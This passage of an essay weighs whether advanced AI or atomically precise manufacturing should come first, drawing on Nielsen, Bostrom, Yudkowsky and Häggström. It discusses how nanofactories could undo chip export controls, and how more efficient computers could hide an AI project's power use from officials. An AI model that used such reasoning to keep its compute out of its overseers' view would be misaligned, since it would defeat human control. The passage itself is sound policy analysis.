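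Those limits are very unequal for AI and APM. A few funders pay for most of the research aimed at APM, so a handful of people could greatly speed it up or slow it down. AI has the backing of many rich companies and several governments. Someone who wanted AI to come first could probably just leave APM alone, but putting APM first would require holding back all of AI's backers for decades or fitting decades of APM research into a few years.

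Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also suggests that public opposition to nuclear power prevented or delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop, even without a direct ban. This criticism is fair for cheap drones, where stopping most of the production would bring most of the benefit, but less convincing for self-copying machines, where Bostrom worries that a single failure could be enough to cause disaster.

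Nielsen's more basic criticism is that people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. A country that feels safe behind a missile shield may be more willing to launch a nuclear attack first, even though the shield seems defensive. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Even vaccines can help an attacker who denies them to the other side. Nielsen worries that funders could make things worse by supporting work because it is labelled "defensive", and he wants independent people to keep re-evaluating each case.

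Yudkowsky asks how each technology would affect the other, which avoids some of this trouble because nobody has to label AI or APM as defensive. But we still have to estimate those effects, and opinions about them may follow fashion. Nielsen notes that in 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, whereas now the reverse is true. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as a way of reducing risk, but he is coming to think that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies may prove essential.

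### What would APM do to controls on AI chips?

Governments can restrict AI hardware today because very few companies can make it. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, which the United States pressured in 2018 to limit its sales to China. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2024. People in the industry told him that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up, perhaps several decades.

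There seems to be no detailed study of how APM would affect such controls, but the nanofactory design suggests that APM would weaken them badly, because a nanofactory could make processors without an EUV scanner. Once a few nanofactories had spread and their owners were using them to make more, governments would have no supplier like ASML to put pressure on.

The first nanofactory might be a bottleneck for a while, since its owner would have a monopoly. Drexler has suggested to Open Philanthropy that manufacturers could build nanofactories that make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. They could exclude powerful processors too. But these limits would only restrict people who had to use someone else's nanofactory, not a government or skilled group that could build its own.

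Governments could also look for heavy electricity use. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators needs about 100 megawatts for the accelerators alone, which is hard to hide. If molecular computers were 45 times as efficient, the lowest gain estimated earlier for general-purpose rod logic, the same computing power would use about 2.2 megawatts, and an electricity company would probably still notice. At 2,200 times the efficiency, it would use about 45 kilowatts, as much as a few dozen homes. At the four-million-fold gain estimated for specialised arithmetic, it would use 25 watts, plus power for memory. Officials' ability to find a hidden AI project might therefore depend on the disputed friction figures for sliding rods.

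If APM came first, losing these controls would raise g, because more groups could build powerful AI without anyone checking their precautions. If AI came first, APM would still let more people build their own powerful AI systems when it arrived, and the existing AI would have to help prevent a bad outcome.

### How the question looks in 2026

AI is now far closer to being transformative than APM is to working. Companies sell AI systems that can write software and help with scientific research, while mechanosynthesis has produced only tiny patterns in laboratories. APM is very unlikely to come first unless governments stop AI development for a very long time.

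Events may still not follow Bostrom's preferred order, because he was comparing APM with a superintelligence that people could control. AI could become good enough to help many groups develop APM before anybody has a superintelligence that can protect against it. In that case AI would have come first, but f might be above 1. Because AI is so far ahead, how well people can control it by the time it makes APM possible matters more in practice than which technology comes first.

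Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. It considers only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die within decades without a medical breakthrough. In the simplest version of his model, as explained in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), a successful superintelligence reduces everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years that someone might otherwise have left. In this model, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is about 97%. Bostrom has said that he doesn't mean this as an acceptable level of risk, and his later models include some of the factors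 that the simple one ignores.

In those models, the best strategy is often to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Mindplex gives a typical pause of weeks to months. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the AI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and then to slow down. If he is right, waiting decades for APM would be a poor way to make AI safer, because most of the useful work couldn't start until the AI existed.

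In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. The conclusion also depends heavily on whose interests are counted. Bostrom's 2002 paper was concerned with humanity's entire future, and anyone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse timing from that point of view too, but set this aside because the paper was already long.

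APM might arrive during an AI pause of several decades, though not during one of a few months. Mindplex lists a build-up of computing hardware among the ways a pause could backfire, because the AI could then spread more suddenly when the pause ended. If APM arrived during the pause, that build-up could be much larger, and governments might no longer be able to enforce the pause by controlling chips. APM weapons could also make the pause more dangerous. In Bostrom's models, the best pause is shorter if the death rate rises during it, for example because of biological weapons designed with AI.
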